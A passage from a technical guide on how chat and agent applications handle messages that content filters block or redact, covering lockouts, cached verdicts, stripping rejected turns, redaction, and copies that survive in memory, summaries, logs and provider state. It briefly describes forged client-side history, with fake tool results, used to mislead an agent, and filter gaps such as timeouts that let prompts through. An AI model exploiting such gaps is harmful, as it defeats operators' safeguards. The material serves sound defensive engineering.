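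Real filters and users won't match these assumptions closely. A nurse who discusses injuries will trigger a violence filter more often than someone asking about library hours, so false alarms probably cluster in fewer conversations than the calculation implies. Many people will also give up or start a new conversation well before turn 20. Some filters give different results for the same text. If every message were rechecked on each turn with an independent result, the expected number of blocked turns would still be 1.97, but about 88 percent of conversations would have at least one blocked turn.

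An operator can reduce false alarms by making the filter less sensitive. IBM's filters give each text a score between 0 and 1 and flag it when the score reaches a threshold. IBM notes that a threshold near 1 produces fewer false alarms but may miss harmful content. To bring a whole-history check down to 0.2 blocked turns in this example, the operator would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1 percent to just under 0.1 percent. The filter could then miss many messages it should catch, and those would reach the model on the first attempt, without any replay.

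### Saving the filter's verdicts

An application can avoid most of the repeated reading by saving each verdict and checking only text that is new or changed. LiteLLM's stored fingerprints work this way. In the 20-turn example, the filter would read each user message once, totaling 4,000 tokens instead of 42,000. The application would still look up a verdict for every message on every turn.

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, an open-source library of filters, can keep a similar record. NVIDIA's *Memory Model Cache* explains that the library saves the prompts it sends to its safety models along with their answers, and reuses an answer when a new prompt matches a saved one exactly, apart from spacing. This works well for single messages, but if the prompt includes the conversation so far, it changes every turn, and the library will rarely find a saved answer.

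Saving verdicts does not fix a lockout. If the application has saved a "block" for an old message, it blocks the next request without running the filter. If it saves only "allow" verdicts, as LiteLLM does, the filter checks the rejected message again and presumably blocks it again. Saving verdicts does help when a filter is inconsistent, because a harmless message that has passed once can't cause a false alarm later. The share of conversations with at least one false alarm falls from 88 percent back to 18. However, a harmful message that passed by mistake can't be blocked later either.

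A saved verdict applies only to the filter that produced it. If the operator adds a rule, text that was allowed earlier may break it. The application should therefore save the version of the rules with each verdict and check the text again when the version changes. The verdict can also depend on where the text is being sent, since a bank may allow some text to go to a model on its own servers but not to an outside company.

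An application can handle threshold changes more easily if it saves the filter's score instead of its verdict. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* describes an interface that returns scores and lets the developer set the threshold. If the operator lowers the threshold from 0.8 to 0.6, the application can compare the saved scores with the new value without sending the text to the filter again.

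A provider may also update its classifier without telling anyone. Lee (2026), in *Content Filter Severity Downgrade*, reported that Azure's filter had blocked a question about the latest IT news as highly violent, then later let it through with a low-severity warning, although the customer had not changed the settings. Microsoft's support staff closed the case by supplying filter settings that blocked the prompts, but they did not confirm that the classifier had changed, so the cause is uncertain. Still, an application that cannot find out when its filter changes should let saved verdicts expire. Anthropic's record of which model answered expires after about an hour, and developers could use a similar limit for verdicts.

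Expiry doesn't help when a later message makes an earlier one a problem. In the bank example, the first half of the card number has a saved "allow", so the filter receives only the second half and allows that as well. To apply rules that depend on several messages, the filter still has to read those messages together on every turn. For a card number, this is a simple pattern search that takes almost no compute, so the bank can repeat it each turn and save verdicts only for its slower classifiers.

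## Keeping the rejected message out of the history

A message removed from the history can't reach the model on a later turn or cause a lockout. If Cursor had removed the basketball question when the hook blocked it, the model would have received "answer the question above" with no question above it. A later request for help with a sorting function would have reached the model.

To remove a rejected message from the history, an application must detect the block, find the text that caused it, delete that text, and leave a message list the provider will still accept. Any of these steps can fail without producing an error.

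### How the application learns of a block

Filters report a block in different ways. Redpanda's Agentic Data Plane, for example, is a gateway that passes requests from applications to model providers. According to *Review Blocked Requests*, the gateway returns an error when it blocks an agent's request, but it answers a chat client as if the model had replied.

| Filter | What the application receives | How code can recognize the block |
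|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Guardrails library | An error and no response | The error type, `GuardrailTripwireTriggered` |
| Amazon Bedrock | A response whose text is the notice | The stop reason, `guardrail_intervened` |
| Redpanda, call from an agent | HTTP error 403 | The error code, `guardrail_intervened` |
| Redpanda, any other call | A reply whose text is the notice | The wording of the notice |

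An error is the easiest signal to handle safely. It stops the program before the turn is saved, so a developer who forgot to handle blocks probably won't save the message.

Redpanda's block notice is the hardest to handle because it arrives as an ordinary reply. When answers stream, the gateway sends the notice as normal events and closes the stream as usual, so the client's software treats it as the model's answer. A typical client will then save the prompt and the notice as a completed turn and send both again with the next request. Redpanda records the block in a trace, but the developer has to look that up separately. Because the developer writes the notice, the application can also detect a block by searching replies for its exact wording.

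Redpanda's setting for anonymizing private data can also block a request. If the provider is Bedrock, it masks the data and sends the masked prompt to the model. With other providers, the gateway stops the request and returns the block notice, so the application gets no redacted version to save in place of the original.

When a Bedrock filter masks a name in the model's answer, Bedrock returns the answer with the same stop reason as a block, so code that discards every turn with that stop reason will throw away usable answers. AWS tells developers to turn on tracing and read the `action` field, which is `ANONYMIZED` for masking and `BLOCKED` for a block. However, the trace also contains the unmasked values, so the application shouldn't write it to an ordinary log.

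A gateway may reject a request because the check failed to run, even though no filter blocked the message. For providers other than Bedrock, Redpanda's gateway rejects the request with error 502 if it can't complete the check. The application should keep that message out of the history until a filter has checked it, but it shouldn't tell the user that the message broke a rule.

Code that checks for one provider's stop reason can also fail when the developer adds another provider. In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts*, Potash (2026) ran a guessing game on models from six companies. The program was supposed to discard unfinished answers, which it recognized by the stop reason `max_tokens`. Google's Gemini returned `MAX_TOKENS` in capitals, so the program accepted the fragments, which affected 33 of Gemini's 68 games. Potash's corrected version ignores capitalization and warns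 about any stop reason it doesn't recognize. The same precaution would help with block signals.

### Finding the text at fault

If an application checks each message separately before saving it, the filter's result shows which message to reject. If the filter checks the whole request and returns a single result, the message that caused the rejection is harder to find.

Potash encountered this problem with two of the six companies. In the largest games, the program sent 1,024 opening paragraphs from Wikipedia in one request of about 126,000 tokens. Z.ai rejected every request of this size, and Moonshot rejected most of them, along with requests half as long. Both returned error 400 for the whole prompt without identifying which paragraph caused the rejection.

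Potash found the paragraphs by bisection, repeatedly splitting the text in half, testing a half, and continuing with whichever half contained the trigger. Narrowing Moonshot's rejection down to individual paragraphs took 105 calls. The calls were cheap because the companies didn't charge for rejected requests and Potash could cut accepted ones off after a few tokens. Three paragraphs triggered Moonshot's filter: one about a class of Taiwanese frigates, one about a Chinese intellectual whom the government had purged, and one about a Hong Kong activist. The paragraph about the activist also triggered Z.ai's filter.

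Moonshot's filter was inconsistent. It let the same request through twice and later blocked it ten times in a row. A false pass sends the search into the wrong half, so Potash accepted a single block but required three passes in a row before treating a request as allowed.

A rough calculation shows how much this rule can help. Suppose the filter misses text it should block one time in six, as it did in those twelve requests, and that each result is independent. Suppose also that there is a single trigger, equally likely to be in either half. Finding it among 1,024 paragraphs takes ten halvings, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If the search trusts a single pass, the chance of at least one wrong turn is

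$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{6}\right)^{10} \approx 58\%.$$

Three passes in a row have a probability of 1/216, which lowers the chance of a wrong turn to about 2 percent. The real benefit is probably smaller, because both misses came before all ten blocks, which suggests the results weren't independent.

A chat application rarely needs such a long search. If the previous request succeeded and this one didn't, the trigger is probably in the messages added since then. If it isn't there, bisecting the 39 messages of a 20-turn conversation takes at most six halvings, or roughly 6 to 18 calls under Potash's rule.

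Bisection doesn't work for every kind of block. For example, if a rule caught a card number split across two messages, bisection could miss it because each half of the conversation might pass on its own. The bank should also run the search on its own filter, because testing pieces of the conversation with an outside provider would send that provider the number again.

Finding the text also doesn't reveal why the filter rejected it, though stripping it requires only its location. Z.ai accepted the paragraph about the activist once Potash had deleted one sentence, but that sentence mentioned both a sexual offense and a political detention, so the deletion didn't show which had triggered the filter.

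### Three ways to strip a message

An application can save a message only after the filter allows it, delete it after a block, or overwrite it with a placeholder.

OpenAI recommends the first method for its Guardrails library, to prevent replay. In Python, it looks like this:

```python
user_message = {"role": "user", "content": text}
try:
    response = await client.chat.completions.create(
        model=MODEL, messages=history + [user_message])
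except GuardrailTripwireTriggered:
    show_notice()
else:
    answer = response.llm_response.choices[0].message.content
    history += [user_message, {"role": "assistant", "content": answer}]
```

The expression `history + [user_message]` creates a temporary list for this request and leaves the saved history unchanged. The last line adds both the user's message and the answer to the saved history, and runs only if the filter has allowed the turn. OpenAI gives the same pattern for TypeScript.

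The method depends on the application controlling when it saves. If a library writes to the session store by itself, the developer may have to delete the message afterward. With the JavaScript version of OpenAI's Agents SDK, the code could be:

```javascript
const before = (await session.getItems()).length;
try {
  await run(agent, text, { session });
} catch (error) {
  if (!(error instanceof InputGuardrailTripwireTriggered)) throw error;
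  while ((await session.getItems()).length > before) {
    await session.popItem();
  }
}
```

This code counts the saved entries before the turn and, after a block, removes entries from the end until the count returns to that number. Removing just one entry could delete part of an answer and leave the user's message in place. This works reliably only if nothing else writes to the session during the turn. If the user sends a second message before the turn ends, the code could delete the wrong entries.

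Strands Agents uses the third method with Bedrock's filter. A developer can set the placeholder's wording:

```python
model = BedrockModel(
    model_id=MODEL, guardrail_id=FILTER_ID, guardrail_version="1",
    guardrail_redact_input=True,
    guardrail_redact_input_message="The input filter removed this message.",
    guardrail_redact_output=True)
```

Although its option names contain "redact", Strands Agents replaces the user's whole input, not just the offending part. This prevents a blocked message from staying in the history and causing later messages to be blocked too. By default, the library replaces only the user's input, so anyone who also wants blocked answers out of the history has to turn on replacement for the model's output.

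| Method | Is the rejected text ever in the history? | What remains of the turn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save after the check | No | Nothing | The application must control when it saves |
| Delete after a block | Yes, until the deletion | Nothing | A crash or another turn can come first |
| Overwrite after a block | Yes, until the overwrite | A placeholder | The code can overwrite the wrong message |

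Saving after the check is the best default. If the program crashes halfway through a turn, the rejected message isn't in the history, whereas the other two methods depend on cleanup code that may never run. However, users may lose a harmless message if the page reloads before the filter has finished. To prevent this, an application can keep a separate copy for display, as long as it never builds a request from that copy.

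### Blocked prompts in Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, each have a `UserPromptSubmit` hook, which does much the same job as Cursor's `beforeSubmitPrompt`. Both are supposed to keep a blocked prompt from reaching the model.

According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, a blocked prompt "never reaches Claude", and Claude Code shows the hook's reason to the user but not to the model. The text can still remain on the user's computer because, by default, Claude Code displays a notice that ends with the original prompt and saves it to the session's transcript file. The setting `suppressOriginalPrompt` removes the prompt from the notice, but the text can still appear in the transcript and in the user's prompt history. Anthropic therefore warns that a blocking hook won't keep a secret off the disk. Because users can resume saved sessions, a reviewer should also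 check that a blocked prompt stays out of resumed sessions.

If a hook script takes longer than 30 seconds, Claude Code by default cancels it and sends the prompt to the model anyway. A developer can change this by setting `onFailure` to `"block"`. If the hook is instead a function written with Anthropic's Agent SDK, a timeout blocks the prompt. Like Cursor's hook, a Claude Code script can't redact the prompt, because it can only add text alongside it.

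Eternal's *[hooks] userpromptsubmit* gave Codex its hook in March 2026, adding code that stops a prompt and keeps it out of the history. The change also covers queued prompts, and hooks that block a prompt while supplying extra context for the model. Codex puts this context in a developer message, separate from anything the user typed. Someone writing a hook could presumably use this context to tell the model that the hook had blocked a prompt and why, which is what the Cursor developer wanted.

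A sample response in Anthropic's documentation both blocks a prompt and supplies extra context. But the documentation describes that context as text that accompanies the submitted prompt, so it is unclear whether Claude Code keeps the context when the prompt is blocked. A developer can test either tool by blocking a harmless prompt and asking the model about it on the next turn.

### Overwriting the wrong message

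Overwriting can remove a harmless message and leave the rejected one in place. This happened in the Python version of Strands Agents when developers combined its default overwriting with a long-term memory component, which adds facts about the user to the message list as an assistant message after the user's message.

| Position | Role | Content | What should happen after a block | What happened |
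|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User | The rejected message | The library overwrites it | It stayed in the history |
| 2 | Assistant | Facts about the user | It stays in the history | The library overwrote it |

In *fix*, a code change proposed by April 2026, the programmer giulio-leone traced the bug to the expression `self.messages[-1]`, which selects the last message in the list whatever its role. Because of the bug, the model lost the facts about the user, and the rejected message could reach it on the next turn. A developer who saw the placeholder in the history might well have thought the overwriting had worked.

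The proposed fix searches backward for the last message with the user role and overwrites it. A reviewer approved of the approach but asked for changes. If the search found no user message, the code would skip the overwriting without a warning. The new test was also too loose, since it checked only that at least one user message had been overwritten. The reviewer asked for it to check the exact expected state. The change was still open in April 2026.

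giulio-leone also pointed out that the Python library already uses such a backward search when it marks the newest message for Bedrock's filter. If so, the unmarked requests after tool use, which affected an earlier copy of the Python code, may no longer occur.

Searching by role may still find the wrong message. Some providers, including Bedrock, put tool results in messages with the user role, so the last user message isn't always something the person typed. It is safer to give each message an identifier when the application creates it, send that identifier to the filter with the text, and use it to overwrite the right message if the filter blocks the text.

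### Tools that act before the verdict

OpenAI's Agents SDK runs input filters alongside the model by default, so a filter may block a message after the model has already used tools. In July 2025, the user adeelmc reported that in version 0.1.0 of the Python library, tools kept running even after the library had raised its error, citing OpenAI's traces of the calls.

What the library leaves in the session after such a block depends on the version:

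- In Python, an entry from October 2025 in OpenAI's *Releases* reads "roll back session changes when Guardrail tripwire is triggered". Earlier versions therefore apparently left some or all of the blocked turn in the session, and later ones should remove it.
- In JavaScript, a streaming run saves the user's input before the turn is complete. A block after that point could leave the input in the session unless the library or the application removes it.
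- JavaScript runs without streaming had a related bug. In version 0.4.13, OpenAI made them wait for the parallel filter before completing the turn. Before that, a turn could apparently finish before the filter had returned its verdict.

None of this shows what the current versions do in every case, particularly in JavaScript. A developer can check by blocking a harmless message and then printing the session's contents.

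Even a complete rollback can cause problems, because it removes tool calls from the history without undoing their effects. Suppose a customer asks a shop's agent to cancel an order, and the filter blocks the message after the agent has canceled it. If the customer asks again in different words, the model has no record of the cancellation and may try to cancel the order again. The application should therefore keep a neutral note of what the tool did, without the rejected text.

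OpenAI runs a check attached to a tool before the tool executes. Such a check could stop the cancellation, but the model would already have received the customer's message.

It is better to finish the input check before the model starts. OpenAI lists input filters as the way to block disallowed requests before the main model runs, but they do so only if the developer turns off the setting that runs them in parallel with the model. The extra wait is reasonable if the agent can send email or move money, and probably unnecessary if it can only answer questions about public opening hours.

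### Leaving a valid message list

If the filter blocks a message before the model starts, the application only has to remove that message. But a filter that runs in parallel with the model, or a rule that an operator adds mid-conversation, may block a message the model has already answered. Removing only that message can then damage the history.

Suppose a library user asks about a loan, and the model looks it up in a database and then answers. That turn contains four messages: the question, the tool call, the tool result and the answer. The table shows what happens if the application later deletes some of them.

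| Messages deleted | Messages left | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Tool call, tool result, answer | The answer has no question and may repeat the rejected text |
| Question, tool call | Tool result, answer | The result has no matching call, so many providers will reject the request |
| Question, answer | Tool call, tool result | The turn stops before the model has answered |
| All four | None | The list is valid |

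The application should therefore delete the whole turn. This is easy if it labels every message with a turn number when it saves it:

```python
history = [m for m in history if m["turn"] != blocked_turn]
```

The application then has to remove the labels before it sends the list, because a provider may not accept extra fields.

If the rejected text is in a tool result, such as a web page, replacing the text with a placeholder is better than deleting it. The application can keep the identifier that links the result to its call. The model can then continue with the task, and the user's question stays in the history.

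The model's answers often repeat what the user wrote. If a bank's customer pastes a card number and the model repeats it in its reply, deleting only the customer's message leaves the number in the history. Later answers may repeat it too, so if a message is blocked after the model has replied, the application should search all the messages that came after it. Summaries and memory can also contain copies.

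The block notice can also trigger the filter. In AWS's example, the filter bans heavy metal, and the notice reads "Sorry, I can't answer questions about heavy metal music." If the application saves this notice as an assistant message, a whole-history check may flag it, and the user could be locked out even though the application had removed their message. A notice that doesn't name the topic avoids this.

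### Telling the model what happened

The main objection to stripping a blocked message is that the model then has no record of it. If the user asks "Why couldn't you answer that?", the model may deny that anything was blocked. If the user instead says "Answer the question above", and the question before the blocked one was about the library's hours, the model would probably answer that one again.

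This matters most for agents, because one that has lost all record of the block may simply propose the same thing again.

Saving a neutral placeholder instead of the rejected message solves most of this. After blocking a card number, the bank's application could save "The input filter removed a message here because it contained a card number." The model can then explain the block and ask the customer to continue without the number, and the provider never receives the digits. An application that saves messages only after the check can also add this placeholder after a block.

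The placeholder should give the general reason for the block without repeating or paraphrasing the message. A placeholder such as "The message asked who the best basketball player is" would let the model answer the blocked question. Sometimes even the general reason reveals too much. If a company's filter blocks messages about a secret merger, a placeholder that mentions the merger discloses it to the provider, so "The input filter removed a message here" is safer.

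If the placeholder is in a user message, the model may treat it as something the person typed, and a user could type a false one. Codex avoids this by using developer messages, and other applications can do the same if their provider accepts them. Otherwise, the placeholder can replace the user's message, followed by a short assistant message such as "Please continue without that information" to keep the usual order of roles. The application should run both texts through the filter once before using them, because a placeholder that the filter rejects would itself cause a lockout.

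## Redacted text and the copies held outside the message list

After a filter redacts a message, the application has to save the redacted version. It already has the original, and the filter may not return the redacted version, so a developer who writes no special code for redaction will probably save the original. A model that received a placeholder for a name on the first turn then receives the real name on the second.

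### A redaction that lasts one turn

Suppose a customer, Mara Lindqvist, uses a library's chat application. The filter redacts names and email addresses only in the newest message. The table shows her first two turns under each way of saving the history.

| | Application saves the original | Application saves the redacted text |
|---|---|---|
| She writes on turn 1 | I'm Mara Lindqvist, mara.lindqvist@example.com. Can I renew my card online? | The same |
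| The model receives | I'm {NAME}, {EMAIL}. Can I renew my card online? | The same |
| She writes on turn 2 | How long does that take? | The same |
| The model receives, as history | I'm Mara Lindqvist, mara.lindqvist@example.com. Can I renew my card online? | I'm {NAME}, {EMAIL}. Can I renew my card online? |

The filter's log would be identical in both cases, with two redactions on turn 1 and none on turn 2.

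Sample code can lead developers into this mistake. *Filter Function*, a guide for the chat application Open WebUI, includes a filter that removes strings of exclamation marks from the last message in the list. That is harmless, but if a developer adapted the filter to remove email addresses, any addresses in earlier messages would remain. Another sample in the guide, which removes keys from the model's answers, goes through all the messages.

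An application can also redact the whole list just before each model call. This doesn't cause lockout, because the filter replaces the old email address and lets the request through. OpenAI's Agents SDK has a hook for this purpose, `callModelInputFilter`, which receives the new input and the session history. But if OpenAI stores the conversation, the SDK sends only the new items, so the hook presumably can't redact the old ones.

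Redacting the list on every turn is a poor substitute for saving the redacted text if the filter is inconsistent. Suppose it misses an email address 2 percent of the time, independently on each turn. If the application saves the redacted text, the chance that the model ever receives the address is 2 percent. If it saves the original and redacts it again on each of 20 turns, the chance is

$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 33\%.$$

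A fixed pattern doesn't have this problem because it gives the same result every time. The safest arrangement is to save the redacted text and still check the whole list, since the filter may find something it missed on turn 1.

Some applications need the original, for example to look up Mara's account. A deprecated LangChain function replaces each private value with a numbered marker and keeps the value in a separate map. According to LangChain's *piiRedactionMiddleware*, the function then puts the value back into the model's response, so a lookup tool gets the real number even though the model never received it. The restored response goes into the agent's saved state, so that state contains private values in both the user's messages and the model's. LangChain warns that the function protects data only from the model provider, and that originals may remain in saved state, logs and tool results.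 If a developer later removed the function, or another program sent the same history, the model would receive the original values.

Placeholders should also stay the same between turns, or the model might treat one customer as two. *PII redaction*, from the documentation of the small agent library Dendrux, describes using the same placeholder for a given email address wherever it occurs, even after the agent has paused and resumed.

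### What the screen shows after a redaction or a block

CrowdStrike, a security company, sells a filter that runs in the browser and intercepts prompts on their way to sites such as ChatGPT. CrowdStrike describes how two of these sites react:

| Filter's action | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Redact | The displayed prompt changes to the redacted text when the answer arrives | The same |
| Block | The prompt stays in the chat history, and the user can't remove or edit it | Claude doesn't add the prompt to the conversation |

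In CrowdStrike's example, a user asks "Do you know the Muffin Man?" and the filter replaces the name. ChatGPT first displays the question as typed, then changes it to the version the model received. This suggests that ChatGPT's servers have the redacted text and would use it on the next turn, though CrowdStrike doesn't report what the next request contained.

It is less clear whether the model could later receive the blocked prompt. The filter stopped it in the browser, so ChatGPT's servers probably never received it, and the copy on the screen may exist only on that page. If the page sends just the next message and an identifier, the model won't receive the blocked prompt. If the page sends its own list of messages, the model might, unless the filter catches the prompt again. Claude's cleaner display is reassuring but doesn't prove that the model won't receive the original text. CrowdStrike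 adds that these sites can change their behavior at any time and that some may keep displaying the original after a redaction.

Other products also separate what the user sees from what the model gets. IBM's *Handling user input* describes a web chat that stores the displayed text and the text for the agent in different fields. Genkit's *Interface ClientTransform* documents a way to redact data before it goes to the user's device while the server keeps the original. On a WordPress support forum, samymsa reported that a chat plugin hid messages from earlier conversations but apparently still included them in the history for the model. The plugin's developer said this was intentional but was open to changing it.

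### Other places the text can survive

Even if neither the screen nor the message list contains the blocked text, the application may have copied it elsewhere before the filter flagged it or before the cleanup removed it.

| Copy | How it can return to the model | How to keep it out |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory | The application adds saved facts to a new conversation | Write memories only from allowed or redacted text |
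| Summary of old turns | The summary takes the place of the old messages | Rebuild every summary that used the rejected message |
| Tool result | A search or database lookup returns the same text | Check results before adding them to the list |
| Edited or resumed conversation | The application loads an older saved version | Strip the saved versions and check again on loading |
| Provider-held state | The provider adds old messages to the next request | Delete the entry at the provider |
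| Logs and traces | Someone uses logged text in a prompt or lets a tool search it | Keep originals out of ordinary logs |

### Long-term memory and summaries

Starting a new chat, as Cursor's staff recommended, doesn't remove anything from long-term memory. *PersistBench* (2026), a set of tests for assistants with memory, describes the usual design. The assistant extracts short statements about the user, such as preferences and past events, and the application adds them to the system context of each new session. Many products add every statement, whatever the user asks. If Mara's email address is in memory, it can reach the model in a conversation where she never typed it. Amazon Bedrock's filter wouldn't scan the address there unless the developer had marked the system prompt for checking.

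A model wrote most of the text in such a memory. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) examined mem0, a library that extracts facts from conversations and shows a model related memories when it writes new ones. In the paper, a run on 2,795 conversation turns produced 967 memories, about one for every three turns. Deleting a message leaves these derived memories in place. Version 2.2.1 of mem0 also copies the text of a deleted memory into its history table, and database files and backups may contain further copies.

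In *AfterDeleteBench* (2026), Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues measured how often a model discloses a secret from such a copy. They gave an agent invented codes, saved a summary of the conversation, then deleted the original record but kept the summary. They then asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, one direct question about each code. The model gave the exact code in 68 percent of 200 cases, and in 64 percent of another 200 with unfamiliar names and wording. It never gave the code in matching conversations where the agent had not received it.

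The summary in this experiment was the old messages joined together, so it always contained the code. The percentages measure how often the model answered correctly. The application sent the summary to the model every time, even when the model failed to repeat the code, so the percentages understate the problem for an operator who wants to keep a card number from the provider.

Saleh and colleagues also tested codes that the memory stored only as separate parts, along with the rule for joining them, so a search for the complete code would have found nothing. Three small models rebuilt the full code in 62 to 99 percent of cases.

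Deleting every summary that used the rejected message and rebuilding those summaries from the remaining messages reduced recovery to zero. This requires a record of which messages went into each summary. The experiment had a complete record, but few real applications are likely to have one. In a system like mem0, where the model writes new memories after reading old ones, the application would have to trace the rejected message through several generations of memories.

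A message can also reveal a secret without stating it. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) placed 456 secrets in long conversations and labeled all the messages that pointed to each one. A language model then chose ten extra messages to delete out of twenty candidates, and 39 to 76 percent of the secrets were still recoverable from the rest. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) describes the same problem within a single chat, where later answers repeat or paraphrase a prompt that the user has deleted.

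Commercial assistants may have this problem too. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) ran about 3,800 sessions on five of them in June and July 2026. They invented two people with 83 personal details each and disclosed them in ordinary conversations. They then deleted all chats and memories and asked about the details one at a time. In some accounts, the text they entered also included phrases such as "remember this", as a pasted email might. The table gives the leakage rate for four of the assistants.

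| Assistant | Memory on | After deletion | Memory on, with "remember" phrases | After deletion, with "remember" phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% | 45.5% | 28.3% |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% | 1.9% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% | 21.4% | 7.9% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% | 19.4% | 5.0% |

The fifth, Replika, had rates of 13.4 and 17.8 percent after deletion. The Copilot figures are odd, since deletion made almost no difference in one condition and removed nearly everything in the other. The study used only two invented people, and the products may have changed while it ran, so these numbers are too rough for ranking the assistants. They also don't show where the surviving details were stored, and a rate could be low partly because the assistant declined to answer.

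The assistants' memory pages left out some of what they had stored. Specific questions recovered on average 21 percentage points more of the 83 details than the pages displayed. Without the "remember" phrases, the Gemini and Copilot pages displayed none of the details. A reviewer who checks only the memory page could therefore miss rejected content.

Memory can also put old details back into the message list. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) simulated 300 users, each with 80 agent sessions. When the agent could read its memory, 38.1 percent of its responses mentioned or assumed a personal detail that came only from an earlier session. The users often confirmed these details, and the agent saved them again. Deleting the memory afterward would leave copies in those responses.

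Kaneko and colleagues compared several remedies. Anonymizing the summaries before saving them kept most of memory's gain in helpfulness but lost most of its gain in consistency between sessions. Telling the agent not to mention or assume personal details worked better. It kept most of both gains and reduced what a reader of the memory could infer to about the level of an agent without memory. However, that instruction won't stop a replay, because the prompt still contains the details and the provider still receives them.

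The studies of deletion examined information that the agent had accepted and someone later deleted; they didn't test an input filter. Their setup most resembles a message blocked after the model has answered it. If the application waits for the filter to finish and writes memories only from text that has passed, there should be nothing in memory to clean up. A developer should check when the memory component runs and whether it reads the original message or the redacted one.

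### Tool results, resumed runs and provider-held state

A tool can return text that the filter has already rejected. Suppose the bank blocks a card number in a customer's message, and the agent then looks up the customer's record, which contains the same number. Amazon Bedrock's filter wouldn't catch it, because it skips tool results in the Converse API. According to AWS, the filter also skips the tool descriptions that the developer sends and the arguments that the model writes when it calls a tool, so rejected content that the model copies into a search query would also pass. The application can check tool results by sending each one to the filter as ordinary text before adding it to the message list.

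The same applies to tools that search old chats or support tickets. If the application stores blocked messages where such a tool can find them, the model may retrieve one by itself.

Resuming a paused agent can skip the filter. In the JavaScript version of OpenAI's Agents SDK, input filters run only on the first user input of a run, and OpenAI notes that passing in a saved state doesn't trigger them again. If the operator adds a rule while an agent is waiting for a manager's approval, the agent resumes with text that the new rule would block. The saved state may also predate a cleanup of the session store and still contain the text that was removed. Edited conversations have a similar weakness because some applications keep the earlier version so that the user can return to it.

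When the provider stores the conversation state, a replay may not need a user. OpenAI offers hosted agent sessions in which a scheduled automation can continue an existing conversation. Rejected content in that conversation could reach the model without a new message, so a check that reads only the newest message would have nothing to inspect.

It can also be hard to confirm that the provider has deleted something. In the bug report *OpenAIConversationsSession loses prior assistant items on gpt-5.4 / gpt-5.5*, a developer found that earlier answers had vanished from the list of a conversation's contents but were still in OpenAI's logs. The developer wanted these harmless answers back, but a message that someone is trying to remove could also be missing from the list and still exist.

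### Logs and traces

A trace records each step of a request, often including the full text. Developers need Amazon Bedrock's trace to tell a masked answer from a blocked one, but it also includes the original values that were masked. In AWS's sample, the answer shown to the user has placeholders for a name and an email address, while the trace contains "Alice Henderson", her full email address, and the model's whole answer from before the masking.

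Text in a log reaches the model only if someone supplies it, for instance by copying real conversations into a prompt as examples or by giving a support agent a tool that searches the logs. Both are common enough that a reviewer should ask about them.

Redacting the log and redacting the request are separate jobs. Databricks' *Redact PII from traces before export* states that its trace redaction changes only the record, so the model still receives the original. LangChain's function changes only what the model receives, so the record keeps the original. Grafana's *PII and secrets redaction* describes one layer that cleans data before the application exports it and another that redacts the request before each model call. A clean trace may therefore show only that the log was redacted, not that the request was.

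### History from the user's device

A browser that holds the message list may still have the version from before the server stripped a message, and send it with the next turn. An honest user could cause this just by leaving a tab open overnight.

An altered list can also mislead the agent or make it run a tool. Strands Agents' *Trusted Message History* points out that messages can contain tool calls and tool results as well as text. Someone could insert a false tool result showing the bank's agent that a customer had passed an identity check. In the Python version of Strands Agents, if the last message contains a tool call, the agent runs that tool immediately without calling the model, so whoever wrote the message chooses both the tool and its arguments.

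Strands Agents provides code that removes tool calls from the end of the list, but warns that false results and other text elsewhere would still reach the model. It mainly advises building the history from the application's own records, or from storage only the application can write to. The browser then sends just the new message and a conversation identifier. The server ignores any history that arrives with them and checks that the conversation belongs to that user.

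If the history has to stay on the device, the server can detect changes with a keyed hash, a short code that only someone with the server's secret key can compute. After each turn, the server calculates

$$\text{code} = \text{HMAC}(k,\ c \,\|\, v \,\|\, L)$$

where $k$ is the key, $c$ the conversation identifier, $v$ a version number, $L$ the message list, and $\|$ means joining the parts together. The browser stores the code with the list and returns both. If anyone has changed a word, the server's recalculated code won't match.

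The version number lets the server reject an old list sent back by the browser. Suppose the operator adds a rule after turn 5, and the server strips a message and issues version 6. Version 5 still has a valid code because the server created that code. To reject version 5, the server must store at least the current version number for each conversation. The code proves only that the list hasn't changed since the server computed it. If the server computes the code before the filter finishes, a list that contains rejected content will pass the check.

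### Keeping an audit copy

Deleting every trace of a blocked message makes the filter hard to manage. An operator who can't read blocked messages can't tell whether the filter was right, answer a customer's complaint, or test a new rule against old cases. Potash could find the cause of Moonshot's rejections only because the rejected text was still available.

The audit copy should be in a separate store from the conversation history. The filter's code can add records to it, but the account that builds prompts shouldn't have permission to read it. This is safer than marking messages as "blocked" in the session store and relying on every query to exclude them, since a single query without that condition would return them all. Search tools, memory components and backups that restore the session store shouldn't include the audit store. Staff access should be logged, and the copies should expire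 after a fixed period.

A map from placeholders to originals needs the same protection. Dendrux keeps the raw history for audit and stores the map alongside the run, so a reviewer can use a dashboard to see either what the model received or what the user wrote. But the program that runs the agent also reads the map when it resumes, so keeping the originals from the model depends on that program being correct.

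It is usually better to keep no readable copy of card numbers and passwords. The application can instead record the time, the rule, the message's identifier and a keyed hash of the rejected value. Saleh and colleagues used such a hash to stop an agent from writing a deleted code back into memory. The hash matched only the exact text, so a paraphrase or different spacing would have passed, and it did not affect copies already in memory.

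The hash needs a key because card numbers are easy to guess. In a 16-digit number, at least the first six digits identify the issuer, and the last is a check digit calculated from the others. That leaves at most nine unknown digits, or a billion possibilities, which a computer could hash within minutes to find the match. With a keyed hash, this works only for someone who also has the key, so the operator should store the key separately from the audit records.

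## Testing that rejected content stays out

A replay takes at least two turns, so a single-message test can't detect one. Some official instructions for testing input filters include only single-message tests. Red Hat's *Chapter 1. Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* has the developer send "What is the capital of France?", which should pass, and then a message with an email address. AWS's *Test your guardrail* has developers try different prompts. These steps are needed to check that the filter works, but they don't show what the application did with a message after the filter blocked it.

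### The marker test

The reviewer invents a harmless marker that would never occur by chance, such as `heron5e0c91ab`, and then:

1. sets the filter to block any message that contains it;
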